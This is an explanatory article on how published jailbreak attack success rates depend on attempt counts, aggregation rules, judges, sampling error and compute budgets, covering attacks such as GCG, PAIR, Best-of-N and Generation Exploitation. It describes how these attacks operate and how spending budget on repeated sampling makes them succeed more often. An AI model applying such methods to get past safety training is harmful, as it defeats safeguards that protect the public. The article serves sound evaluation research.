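# How much published jailbreak results depend on hyperparameters and undocumented settings

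## What does an attack success rate measure?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content it would normally refuse, such as instructions for fraud or building a weapon. Researchers study jailbreaks to find weaknesses in models and to test whether defences remove them. They usually report the results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of tested harmful requests on which an attack succeeds according to some judge. A paper might report an ASR of 65% for a new attack and 40% for an older one, and conclude that the new attack is better.

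Researchers rely heavily on the attack success rate because they have no agreed measure of how hard a model is to break. In image recognition, researchers fix in advance how far an attacker may alter a picture's pixels, so everyone attacks under the same limit. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that language has no such standard. Researchers instead rank models by how often, or how quickly, a collection of known attacks breaks them. The attack success rate comes from a procedure with several stages, each with settings that can change the result.

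### One request through the pipeline

A test request might ask for help building a phishing website, a fake page that collects passwords. The request comes from a test set, and the choice of test set is itself a setting. The commonly used AdvBench has 520 requests, and StrongREJECT has 313. Many papers use only part of a set. Beyer and colleagues list evaluations on 40, 50, 100 and 159 requests, often with little or no explanation of how the requests were chosen.

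The attack then turns the request into the text sent to the target model (the model under attack). Settings at this stage include how many steps (rounds of search) the attack runs, how many searches run in parallel, how many candidate prompts each step tries, and when the search stops. Some attacks use a second language model to help, which has its own settings.

Software adds text around the user's message before the target model receives it. A system prompt, if there is one, puts standing instructions before the message, and a chat template adds the fixed text and special tokens that mark who is speaking. Many researchers also run compressed copies of the model to save memory, so the numerical precision of its weights matters too.

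The target model writes its response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Temperature controls how random each choice is, and greedy decoding removes the randomness by always taking the most probable token. Other settings control how many candidate tokens are considered, the random seed and the maximum length. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) ran eight attacks on 50 requests against three small open models. For two of the models, it used a temperature of 0.8, top-k 40, top-p 0.9, a repetition penalty of 1.1 over the last 64 tokens, a context of 2,048 tokens and seed 0. The third model had different settings.

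A judge labels the response as a success or a failure. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model with written instructions, and somebody has to decide what success means. *HarmBench* (2024), a widely used evaluation framework, counts a harmful program with bugs or an answer with a warning attached as a success, but not a vague or very short answer.

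The last step is to aggregate the judge's verdicts. Suppose the target model gets five attempts at the phishing request, each producing one response that can be judged, and the judge marks one of the five as successful. The evaluator chooses the rule that determines whether the request counts as a success, and this rule differs between papers.

### Four families of attack

A fixed template is a text, often a role-play scenario, into which the attacker pastes any request. Repeated sampling sends the same request many times and relies on the randomness of decoding to eventually produce a harmful answer. In rewriting attacks, of which PAIR is the best known, another language model rephrases the request and revises it using the target model's replies. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a gradient search method, uses the target model's gradients to build, step by step, a suffix of tokens that makes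 a compliant answer more likely.

These families differ widely in how many responses they give the judge. With its default settings, GCG runs 500 steps and then submits one response, while PAIR can draw up to 60 responses from the target model, by Beyer and colleagues' count. A template takes almost no compute to use but may work only on some targets. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark with a leaderboard, includes a popular template that works well on the open model Vicuna but fails on every request against Llama 2 and the GPT models. OpenAI may have patched the GPT models against it.

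### The formula

Older definitions pass over the number of attempts. In *JailbreakEval* (2024), a toolkit for comparing judges, the ASR is the number of requests whose one judged result is a success, divided by the number of requests. Nguyen and colleagues write out a more general version. Let there be n requests, let qᵢ be the i-th request, and let yᵢₜ be the target model's response to it on attempt t. The judge J returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and K is the most attempts any request may have. Then

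ASR(J, K) = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[ J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for at least one t ≤ K ]

The term after the sum sign equals 1 if the judge counts any attempt at request i as a success, and 0 otherwise. The formula gives a one-shot rate when K = 1 and a best-of-K rate when K is larger. The best-of-K rate can rise with K even when no single attempt becomes more effective.

Suppose a test makes five attempts at each of four requests, and the judge marks one attempt as successful for the first request, none for the second, all five for the third and none for the fourth. Six of the 20 responses are successes, or 30%. The best-of-5 ASR is 50%, because two of the four requests have at least one success, and a request with one success counts as much as a request with five. For this reason, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the name misleading, because it suggests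 a fraction of attacks when the metric usually reports a fraction of goals (the requests in this example).

Usage varies, though. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) counts responses. Across eight open-weight models, 11.08% of responses to 264 plain prompts were unsafe, and 18.65% were unsafe after 11 attacks had transformed the prompts. If the benchmark had instead counted a prompt as broken whenever any of the 11 attacks worked on it, the second figure would have been at least as high, and probably much higher.

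Chouldechova and colleagues found that "Top-1" has been used for two different measures, the share of requests on which at least one of several prompts succeeds and the ASR of the single best prompt. If two prompts each succeed on 30 of 100 requests, with no overlap, the ASR is 60% by the first measure and 30% by the second.

### When two rates are comparable

In the earlier example, the new attack had a success rate of 65% and the old one 40% on the responses somebody collected. Concluding that the new attack is better requires a claim about requests nobody has tried yet, and it assumes that this kind of success rate is a sensible way to define "better". Chouldechova and colleagues therefore treat an ASR as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds on a request from some population, given a definition of success and a set of limits on the attacker. They set two conditions that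 together are enough to make a comparison of ASRs meaningful.

The first is conceptual coherence, which requires the two underlying probabilities to be comparable quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues use the analogy of a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on standard care. If the trial had instead compared two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under standard care, a gap could appear even between identical treatments, because more patients live for two years than for three. Enrolling more patients would make the estimate of that gap more precise but no more meaningful. They found a similar mismatch in a well-known jailbreak comparison, which used one judged response per request for one attack and the best of 392 for the other.

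Measurement validity, the second condition, requires each ASR to measure its intended quantity accurately. It can fail if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's responses than on another's, or if some requests don't ask for anything prohibited. One large study used 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of major AI providers. With no attack applied, they counted as successes between 31% and 52% of the time depending on the model, and 80% to 94% of the time in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political category, they judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one, be borderline for seven, and not violate it for two. Others might classify a request or two differently, but a high ASR on such a set partly reflects a willingness to answer legitimate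 questions.

A reader can often check coherence from the methods section if it states the number of attempts and the aggregation rule. Validity is harder to check because the reader needs the requests, the responses and some independent labels.

### Sampling error

Two rates can meet both conditions and still differ by chance, since each comes from a limited list of requests. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the observed ASR is 50%. The standard error, the typical distance between an observed rate and the true one, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 150), or about 4.1 percentage points. Beyer and colleagues give the 95% confidence interval as 41.7% to 58.3%. If researchers drew many sets of 150 requests from the same population and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many requests.

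The usual approximate 95% confidence interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly on small test sets. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Position*, 2025), these intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. When the observed rate is 0% or 100%, the interval shrinks to a single point, implying no uncertainty. Jailbreak tests produce these rates fairly often. When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2, their keyword judge found no successes. The usual interval for this result is 0% to 0%, whereas the Wilson score interval, one of the replacements Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0% to about 7%.

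Most claims in the literature concern a difference between two rates, and a difference is noisier than either rate alone. Let attack A succeed on 50 of 100 requests and attack B on 40 of another 100. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the difference as the square root of the two squared standard errors added together:

√(0.50 × 0.50 / 100 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 100) = √0.0049 = 0.07

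The difference is 10 points, with a 95% interval from −3.7 to 23.7 points. The data are compatible with A being much stronger or B being slightly stronger. When two attacks have success rates near 50% and each is tested on 100 requests, the difference has to reach about 14 points before the interval excludes zero.

Testing both attacks on the same 100 requests usually narrows this. Some requests are easy for almost any attack and others are hard, and with separate lists one attack may simply have drawn the easier requests. On a shared list that source of luck cancels out. Keep the totals of 50 and 40, and suppose the outcomes fall like this:

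| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 35 | 15 |
| A fails | 5 | 45 |

The attacks get the same result on 80 requests and differ on the other 20. Subtracting B's result from A's on each request gives 15 values of +1, five of −1 and 80 zeros. The standard error of their average is 4.4 points, so the interval for the difference becomes 1.4 to 18.6 points, which excludes zero. McNemar's test, which is common for such data, uses only the two disagreement counts. If the attacks were equally strong, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would be 0.041 (the p-value).

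The gain from pairing depends on how strongly the two attacks' scores are correlated across requests. In Miller's formula, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by twice the covariance of the two sets of scores, divided by n, so uncorrelated scores bring no gain. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that on a coding test of 164 problems, pairing lowers the smallest detectable difference between two typical models from 11 points to 8. That is a test of ability, and scores may be less correlated between attacks from different families than between models. For variants of a single attack, the gain can be large. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports two variants that succeeded on 52 and 28 of the same 100 prompts against Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a paired p-value of 3 in a million. An unpaired test on those totals gives about 5 in 10,000.

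Pairing works especially well for evaluating defences, because researchers can run the same attack tasks with the defence on and off. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, pooled 1,050 such pairs. The defence stopped 385 attacks that had succeeded without it, and another 11 attacks succeeded only with the defence on.

Sampling more responses to each request does not replace testing more requests. Miller warns that several answers to one question are not independent draws, so error bars that treat them as independent are wrong. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of randomness in jailbreaks, runs 1,000 prompts under five random seeds each and computes its intervals as though it had 5,000 independent cases. If the five runs on each prompt always agreed, the correct intervals would be about 2.2 times as wide. The correct width is presumably somewhere between that and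 the reported width.

Beyer and colleagues, who want larger test sets, concede that 50 requests can establish a large effect, and an attack that succeeds on nearly all of them needs little statistical analysis. Gaps of five or ten percentage points are harder to assess, and so are results published only as totals. As a case study, they took OpenAI's 2024 report that its o1 model improved on existing models both in refusing harmful requests and in answering harmless ones. They had to estimate the counts by counting pixels in a chart. On 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, o1 responded properly to 232 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 222. An unpaired test gives p ≈ 0.12, but both models faced the same 250 prompts, and the totals do not show where they disagreed. McNemar's test, which is paired, gives p ≈ 0.002 if Sonnet failed on all 18 prompts that o1 failed on plus ten more, and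 p ≈ 0.18 if the two models never failed on the same prompt. Beyer and colleagues add that OpenAI's larger internal test sets did support its claim.

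## How does the number of attempts change a reported rate?

Suppose a request has the same probability p of success on every attempt, and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. A best-of-K rate counts the request as a success unless every attempt fails, so the request counts with probability

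1 − (1 − p)^K

An attack that works once in a hundred tries looks weak when tested with a single try. Its chance of succeeding at least once is about 60% with 90 tries and about 98% with 392. The table shows the same calculation for three values of p, the success rate per try.

| p | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 90 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.6% | 32.4% |
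| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 59.5% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 99.0% | over 99.9% |

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds grows almost in proportion to K while K × p is small. It passes 50% at about K = 0.7/p, which is 69 attempts when p is 1%.

### Why the average p is not enough

The formula applies to one request. A test set contains many requests, each with its own p, so the best-of-K rate is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^K across them. Two test sets with the same average p can therefore have very different best-of-K rates.

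If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averages 0.2 across requests, the one-shot rate is 20%, but the best-of-49 rate depends on how p varies between requests. If every request has p = 0.2, the best-of-49 rate is above 99.9%. If a fifth of the requests have p = 1 and the rest have p = 0, the rate stays at 20% however often the attacker tries. Greedy decoding produces roughly this pattern, since the same prompt keeps getting the same response. In an intermediate case, a fifth of the requests have p = 0.96 and the rest have p = 0.01. The average is still 0.2, and the best-of-49 rate is 51%.

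For a given average p, the best-of-K rate is highest when every request has the same p. Putting a published one-shot rate into the formula therefore gives an upper limit, which is often far above the actual best-of-K rate. Settings can also change how much p varies between requests without changing its average. In tests by Chouldechova and colleagues, higher temperatures raised best-of-49 rates in this way, while most one-shot rates barely changed.

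A researcher who has recorded n attempts at each request can calculate the rate for any K up to n without assuming anything about the spread. If c of the n attempts succeeded, the chance that K of them picked at random include at least one success is 1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K), where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. Two successes in 100 attempts give 19% for K = 10. Averaging these chances over all requests gives the best-of-10 rate. Estimating the rate for a K larger than n is harder.

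### Predicting the rate at large K

Measuring a best-of-1,000 rate directly on 159 requests can take 159,000 responses for each attack and target model, so researchers try to extrapolate from fewer. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues tested an attack that resends a request many times with random changes, such as altered capitals. They found that −log(ASR), where ASR is the attack success rate, falls roughly as a power law, a × K^(−b), in the number of attempts K. When the ASR is high, −log(ASR) is close to the share of requests still unbroken, so each tenfold increase in attempts cuts that share by about the same factor.

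The chance that a single request survives K attempts falls exponentially, much faster than the power law seen in the average. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced this difference to the variation in p across requests. After K attempts, nearly all the requests with p well above 1/K have been broken, and most of those left have p around 1/K or lower. The average at large K therefore depends on how many requests have p close to 0. They proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears exactly when the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b−1). Llama 3 8B was an exception in the earlier data because its ASR rose faster than any power law. The attack had broken every request on that model within the sampling budget, so the cluster of requests with p near zero was missing.

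SABER, a forecasting method from Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, models this spread explicitly. It assumes that p follows a Beta distribution across requests. The Beta is a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. A smaller α puts more requests near p = 0. The researcher makes n attempts at each request, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. For large K, the Beta assumption implies

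unbroken share at K ≈ unbroken share at n × (n / K)^α

If 25% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.37, then 1,000 attempts should leave about 25% × 10^−0.37, or 11%, unbroken. A larger α means the success rate rises faster with more attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, α was 0.16 for an attack with trained suffixes and 0.37 for random text changes. The suffixes did better on one attempt, but the text changes had overtaken them by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, the text changes had broken 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the suffixes.

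To check the forecasts, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests, for 12 combinations of attack, target model and judge. They then predicted the best-of-1,000 rate from only 100 attempts per request, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true p, was off by 12.04 points on average. For example, a request whose p is 0.3% has a 74% chance of producing no success in 100 attempts. The simpler method would then put its p at zero, even though 1,000 attempts would produce at least one success 95% of the time.

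These are good forecasts, though half of the 12 true rates were above 97%. On the other six, the average error was 2.5 points. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, by up to 6 points, and underestimating is more dangerous than overestimating in a safety test. The Beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test for only nine of the 12 combinations. Feng and colleagues attribute the failures to borderline test results or to too many requests with p near 0 or 1.

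A Beta distribution also implies that every request is eventually broken. If a filter blocks some requests completely, the rate levels off below 100%. Feng and colleagues give a version of the model with a share of unbreakable requests, but 100 attempts can hardly distinguish p = 0 from p = 0.01%. With 10,000 attempts, a request with p = 0.01% has a 63% chance of being broken at least once.

At very large K, the size of the test set also matters. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports a run of 10,000 attempts that did not follow a power law even early on. A power law has a constant exponent, but the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. The curve seemed to turn exponential at around 1,000 attempts, which the paper attributes to the finite list of requests. Once the attack has succeeded on nearly every request, the remaining failures come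 from the single hardest one and follow its own exponential curve, so a forecast for that many attempts depends heavily on one request.

A curve fitted to plain requests also may not carry over to an attack. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that the success rate grew slowly, at a polynomial rate, without injected attack text and exponentially with it. That would fit Schaeffer and colleagues' account if the attack text moves the hardest requests away from p = 0. Those requests matter most at large K, so it makes sense to give them a larger share of the samples, as *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends for hard problems in general.

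### Generation Exploitation and GCG

In 2023 Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies only the decoding settings. They reported an attack success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, and concluded that their attack was more effective. The comparison is mismatched, and Chouldechova and colleagues likened it to a trial comparing two-year survival with three-year survival.

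Generation Exploitation's 89% is in effect a best-of-392 rate. For each request, the attack drew eight responses under each of 49 decoding configurations, a scoring model picked one of them, and a classifier judged that one. Huang and colleagues had trained the scoring model in the same way as the judge, on similar data. When Chouldechova and colleagues let the judge itself pick from all the responses, the ASR was only modestly higher. GCG ran for 500 steps and then produced a single response from its final suffix. Because the judge saw one response per request in both cases, a reader could easily take both figures for one-shot rates.

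The extra attempts could account for the whole gap of 58 points. GCG failed on 69% of the requests, and to reach 89% it would have to break 84% of those at least once in 392 tries. A p of about 0.5% on each request would be enough. The published rates do not show whether p was that high, so Generation Exploitation might still do better if both methods had the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest one way to compare them. GCG builds a suffix at each of its 500 steps, so a researcher could judge responses to 392 of those suffixes and count a request as broken if any of them succeeds. An attacker could also sample many responses using one good suffix, and *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) builds such sampling into optimisation-based attacks.

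*Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) later compared the two attacks with fewer attempts for Generation Exploitation, 50 responses per request, and again ran GCG for 500 steps. Generation Exploitation's rate was 72% and GCG's was 56% on Llama 2 7B, and the rates were 50% and 51% on Llama 3 8B. The models, requests and judge all differ from those of 2023, so the smaller number of attempts is only one possible reason for the narrower gap. The paper describes its measure as a "top-1" rate, with a single response for each jailbreak prompt, and gives the exception for Generation Exploitation in the next sentence, so a reader who looks only at the results table would miss it.

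### Repeating the plain request

Papers often include a baseline in which the researchers send each request without an attack. Chu and colleagues did this for their 160 requests, and Llama 2 7B had a baseline rate of 31%. The best of their 17 attacks reached 88% on that model, and seven did worse than the baseline. The baseline used one response per request, while most of the stronger attacks had up to 50 rounds of revision per request, or 50 responses in the case of Generation Exploitation.

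Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unmodified requests a similar number of attempts, sampling 50 responses to each at an unusually high temperature of 2.0. They counted a request as a success if any response passed. The success rate was 83%, higher than Chu and colleagues reported on Llama 2 for any attack except the best one.

The 83% and the 88% come from different judges. Chu and colleagues asked GPT-4 three questions about each response, while Chouldechova and colleagues used the classifier from the Generation Exploitation paper and expected the two judges to mostly agree. Many of these 160 requests also don't ask for anything prohibited, which made it easier for repeated sampling to succeed.

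A test by Nguyen and colleagues avoids some of these problems. They sent 50 unmodified AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each, at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. With one response per request, none of the 50 succeeded under any of their three judges. With 100 responses, the rate was 80% under the Generation Exploitation classifier and 50% under a Qwen3 model following StrongREJECT's scoring instructions. When they read the responses themselves, using informal criteria, they put the rate at about 42%. If the classifier overcounted successes as much in Chouldechova and colleagues' test, the 83% is too high, especially since each extra attempt is another chance for a judge to count a failed response as a success.

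Even so, 42% is far above zero. A model can look perfectly safe in one test and fail half of another if the tests allow different numbers of attempts. If every attempt had a 0.7% chance of success, about half the requests would be jailbroken within 100 attempts each, yet a test with one attempt at each of 50 requests would still give a 0% success rate about 70% of the time.

A best-of-K result for a new attack therefore needs a baseline with the same K, and both groups of researchers ask for one. An attack that reaches 85% in 50 attempts adds little if the plain request reaches 80% with the same judge and number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest an even stronger baseline that makes random changes to the prompt, as in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*.

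### When each rate is the right one

A best-of-K rate is appropriate when an attacker can retry easily and recognise a useful answer. For example, someone who wants the text of a phishing page can keep asking until a response looks right. K should be the number of times this person could try before running out of money or patience, or losing the account. If 391 of 392 answers are wrong and the attacker cannot tell which one is correct, the best-of-392 rate overstates the danger.

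A one-shot rate is the better measure when only the first response matters, such as when an application acts on a model's output automatically or a provider suspends an account after one flagged message. It also suits comparisons between two prompts, because neither can gain from extra tries.

Providers may instead want to know whether any harmful response will appear somewhere in their traffic. Feng and colleagues show that the calculation then depends on whether the attempts concern the same request. In the fitted values for random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, p averages about 15%. Ten attempts at one randomly chosen request succeed at least once about 50% of the time. Ten attempts at ten different requests succeed at least once about 80% of the time, because a request with a low p takes up only one attempt. When the requests differ, the average p is enough to calculate this chance,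 and a one-shot rate provides that average if the test requests resemble the harmful traffic. With billions of queries a day, even very rare failures will occur, so *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* proposes a method for estimating harmful-output probabilities too small to measure by ordinary sampling.

### Attacks that learn from earlier responses

The expression (1 − p)^K assumes that failure teaches the attacker nothing. In PAIR, the fifth prompt depends on the target model's first four replies. Let p₁ be the chance that the first attempt succeeds, p₂ the chance that the second succeeds given that the first failed, and so on. The chance of success within K attempts is then

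1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_K)

Suppose an attack's first attempt has a 5% chance of success. If five attempts are independent and each has that same chance, the chance of at least one success is 23%. If the attack learns from earlier attempts and its chances rise from 5% to 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%, the total is 56%. If it keeps reusing a bad idea and its later chances fall to 1%, the total is 9%. The one-shot rate for the first prompt is 5% in all three cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Nguyen and colleagues give the same warning about their own example of 90 attempts at p = 1%.

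Parts of such an attack may still be independent. Nguyen and colleagues ran PAIR as three separate streams, each with up to three rounds of revision. If the streams share no information, the simple formula applies with K = 3 and p as the chance that a whole stream succeeds. Using K = 9 and the success rate of a single response would be a mistake. SABER also assumes that attempts are independent, so its small errors on attacks that meet this assumption are weak evidence of how well it would predict PAIR.

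## How do step counts and compute change which attack looks strongest?

Two attacks that make the same number of attempts can use very different amounts of compute per attempt. One may paste the request into a ready-made template, while another may search for hours before it produces a single response. A comparison therefore also depends on how many steps each attack takes, how much compute each step uses, and the unit researchers use to measure that compute.

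### What one step costs

In a forward pass, a language model reads a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. A backward pass computes how changes to the input would change that prediction. Each GCG step uses one backward pass to find promising token swaps in the suffix, then runs a forward pass on each of 512 altered suffixes and keeps the best one. Beyer and colleagues count 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes per request for 500 steps.

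PAIR runs for up to 60 steps, and each step takes one generation from the attacker model, one from the target model and one from the judge. At 500 tokens per generation, the attacker and target together need about 60,000 forward passes, and the judge adds more. By this count, GCG uses roughly four times as much compute as PAIR.

Counting passes understates the gap, because a GCG pass processes many tokens at once and a generation pass usually adds only one. Counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic operations a computer performs, accounts for this difference. *Tail-Aware Adversarial Attacks* (Beyer, Scholten et al., 2025) puts one GCG step against Llama 3.1 8B at 3.3 × 10^14 FLOPs, one PAIR step at 9.7 × 10^13, and one sampled response of 256 tokens at 3.8 × 10^12. By these figures, 500 GCG steps take about 28 times as many FLOPs as 60 PAIR steps.

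Template attacks and Best-of-N, which resends a request with random text changes, do no search of this kind, so each step is one more template or altered request. The table applies the same compute estimates to three attacks at full length, leaving out the judge. The range for Best-of-N depends on how much compute it takes to read each altered prompt.

| Attack | Responses from the target | FLOPs per request |
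|---|---|---|
| GCG, 500 steps | 1 | 1.7 × 10^17 |
| PAIR, 60 steps | 60 | 6 × 10^15 |
| Best-of-N, 10,000 attempts | 10,000 | 4 to 6 × 10^16 |

GCG is the cheapest of the three by responses and the most expensive by computation.

Even the reported default length of an attack can vary. Beyer and colleagues give GCG's default as 500 steps in one place and 250 in another, so a results table that lists only "GCG, default settings" could mean either. PAIR's published results are based on up to 60 responses by one count and up to 90 by another.

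### Dividing a budget between steps and samples

Papers often describe GCG as slow and inefficient, but usually after running it to its full length. Beyer and colleagues argue that far fewer steps achieve a substantial success rate and use compute more efficiently. In their runs on 100 HarmBench requests, 250 steps were enough to reach a 91% success rate on Llama 2 7B. They judged the prompt from every step and counted a request as broken if any of those prompts worked, so the 91% is close to a best-of-250 rate rather than a one-shot rate.

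*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* separates the effect of running more steps from the effect of sampling more responses. The researchers ran GCG and four other attacks on 100 HarmBench requests, saved the prompt from each step, and then sampled many responses to each saved prompt. They could then calculate what any split of the budget between steps and responses would have achieved. On Llama 3.1 8B, one GCG step uses as much computation as 92 extra responses. The last column below uses that ratio to express each total amount of computation in responses.

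| GCG steps | Responses sampled | ASR on Llama 3.1 8B | Cost, in responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 46% | 50 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 65% | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1 | 22% | 461 |
| 5 | 50 | 46% | 510 |
| 250 | 1 | 37% | 23,001 |
| 250 | 50 | 79% | 23,050 |

After 250 steps, sampling 49 more responses adds 0.2% to the computation and raises the success rate by 42 points, to 79%. Five steps with 50 responses reach 46%, which is at least as good as 250 steps with one response, and use about a forty-fifth of the computation. Those five steps may have added nothing, because 50 responses to the plain request also gave 46%. That comparison is approximate, since the plain-request figures come from a separate test of different temperatures. The full 250 steps do help, because even 1,000 responses to the plain request fell well short of 79%.

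The best way to divide compute between steps and responses depends on the target model. On a version of Llama 2 7B with extra training to recover after a partly compliant opening, the attack succeeded on 4% of requests with either five steps and 50 responses or 250 steps and one response. With 250 steps and 50 responses, it succeeded on 52%. An evaluator who had limited either steps or responses would have judged this model nearly unbreakable.

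Across the attacks, stopping optimisation earlier and sampling 100 to 200 responses matched the harm achieved by the usual single response with the least computation. In the best cases, this cut computation by a factor of about 100. For higher levels of harm, the best number of samples was at or near 500, the most the researchers tried, so the true optimum may be higher. It made little difference whether they took the samples all at the end, evenly across the steps or in a late block.

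They also checked whether later prompts in a search were better than the first. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, improved consistently. For the other attacks, a higher step count mostly adds more attempts, each about as likely to succeed as the first.

Sampling more responses also changed which model looked safer. With 250 GCG steps and one response, Gemma 3 1B had an ASR of 20%, against 37% for Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 responses, Gemma's rate was 87% and Llama's was 79%. The second gap is small for 100 requests, but Gemma clearly no longer looked safer.

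A Best-of-N attacker also has to choose how many responses to sample from each altered request before altering it again. *Escaping Alignment* shows that the best number depends on how compute is counted. If every response counts equally, the best number is one, because a fresh alteration gives a more independent chance of success than a second response to the same text. But the model has to process each new prompt before answering it, and can reuse that work for further responses to the same prompt. If processing the prompt takes as much compute as generating one response, the best number in the paper's fitted model is about four. If it takes as much as generating four responses, the best number is about nine. This is consistent with the much larger numbers for GCG, where each new prompt takes far more compute.

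### Equal limits on target calls

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks under the same limits on target calls, counting each response from the target model as one call. One of the attacks was TAP, in which an attacker model grows a tree of rewritten prompts and prunes the weak branches. On 200 HarmBench requests against Llama 3.1 8B, TAP had a higher attack success rate than Best-of-N after five calls (60.5% vs. 43.5%) but a lower one after 100 calls (91.5% vs. 96.0%).

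The first gap is well supported, with a 95% interval of 7 to 27 points when the two results are treated as unpaired. The second gap is 4.5 points, with an interval from just below zero to 9 points, so the evidence that Best-of-N caught up is stronger than the evidence that it won. The outcome also differs between target models. On GPT-4o, TAP was still far ahead after 100 calls, at 85.0% to 54.5%, while on the open model gpt-oss-20b, Best-of-N won by 92.0% to 58.0%.

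Of the eight attacks that He and colleagues compared across budgets, ReNeLLM, which rewrites the request and places it inside a scenario, had the highest average success rate at every budget. That lead may not extend to newer models. In a separate test with 20 calls and a different judge, ReNeLLM averaged 35.3% and TAP 35.0% on GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### The DeepInception and rewriting reversal

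Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal on Vicuna 7B when they compared a rewriting attack with DeepInception, a template that wraps the request in layers of fiction. In their first comparison, DeepInception got one response per request, while rewriting got up to 25, from five separate searches of up to five rounds each. Rewriting won by 64% to 32%.

They then allowed DeepInception five responses and cut rewriting to a single search of up to five rounds. DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%, so rewriting went from leading by 32 points to trailing by 50.

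The second comparison changed the structure of the rewriting attack as well as the number of attempts, so equal attempts may not be the only reason the ranking reversed. Each revision builds on the previous one, so a search that starts with a poor idea may keep revising it for all five rounds. The original version ran five searches from five starting points, and the evaluation chose among only the five final revisions, not all 25 responses. The loss of four starting points may therefore matter more than the loss of 20 responses.

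Two further runs would help separate the effect of the response limit from that of the number of starting points. One would use five searches of one round each, which keeps the limit of five responses but restores the five starting points. The other would use one search of 25 rounds, which restores the original number of responses but keeps the single starting point. Nguyen and colleagues ran neither, and say their experiment can't isolate the effect of the response limit. They also ran each version only once, on 50 requests.

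The two attacks also didn't use equal amounts of compute. The rewriting attack uses the target model itself to rephrase prompts and check for refusals, and those calls don't count toward the limit of five responses.

### Target calls, FLOPs, and money or time

He and colleagues prefer to count target calls because every attack without access to a model's internals has to make them, and anyone can count them. Providers also restrict them through rate limits and account bans. But target calls leave out work done elsewhere. To reach a 60% success rate on Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM needed one target call and PAIR needed 13, but ReNeLLM averaged 17.5 calls to its attacker model, compared with 7.1 for PAIR. The count also leaves out the labour of writing templates, such as one from an attack called CodeAttack that broke 62% of requests on its first call.

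An attacker can also run the search on another model. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, optimised GCG suffixes on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and then used them on Qwen3 8B, where the suffixes reached 15%. A count of calls to Qwen3 would include none of the optimisation.

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure cost in FLOPs instead, following the tradition in computer security of asking how much work it takes to break a system. They use a standard approximation for a forward pass:

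FLOPs ≈ 2 × N × L

Here N is the number of parameters and L is the number of tokens. A template step includes generating the target's response and running the judge on it, and a PAIR step adds running the attacker model. In the paper's version of GCG, each step also includes 128 candidate passes over the prompt and suffix, plus the gradient calculation.

Measuring attacks by compute instead of queries can change which one looks strongest. After ten queries against an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, PAIR had a success rate of 75%, compared with 67% for templates. But to reach a 50% success rate, PAIR needed 79.9 trillion FLOPs per request, while templates needed 40.9 trillion.

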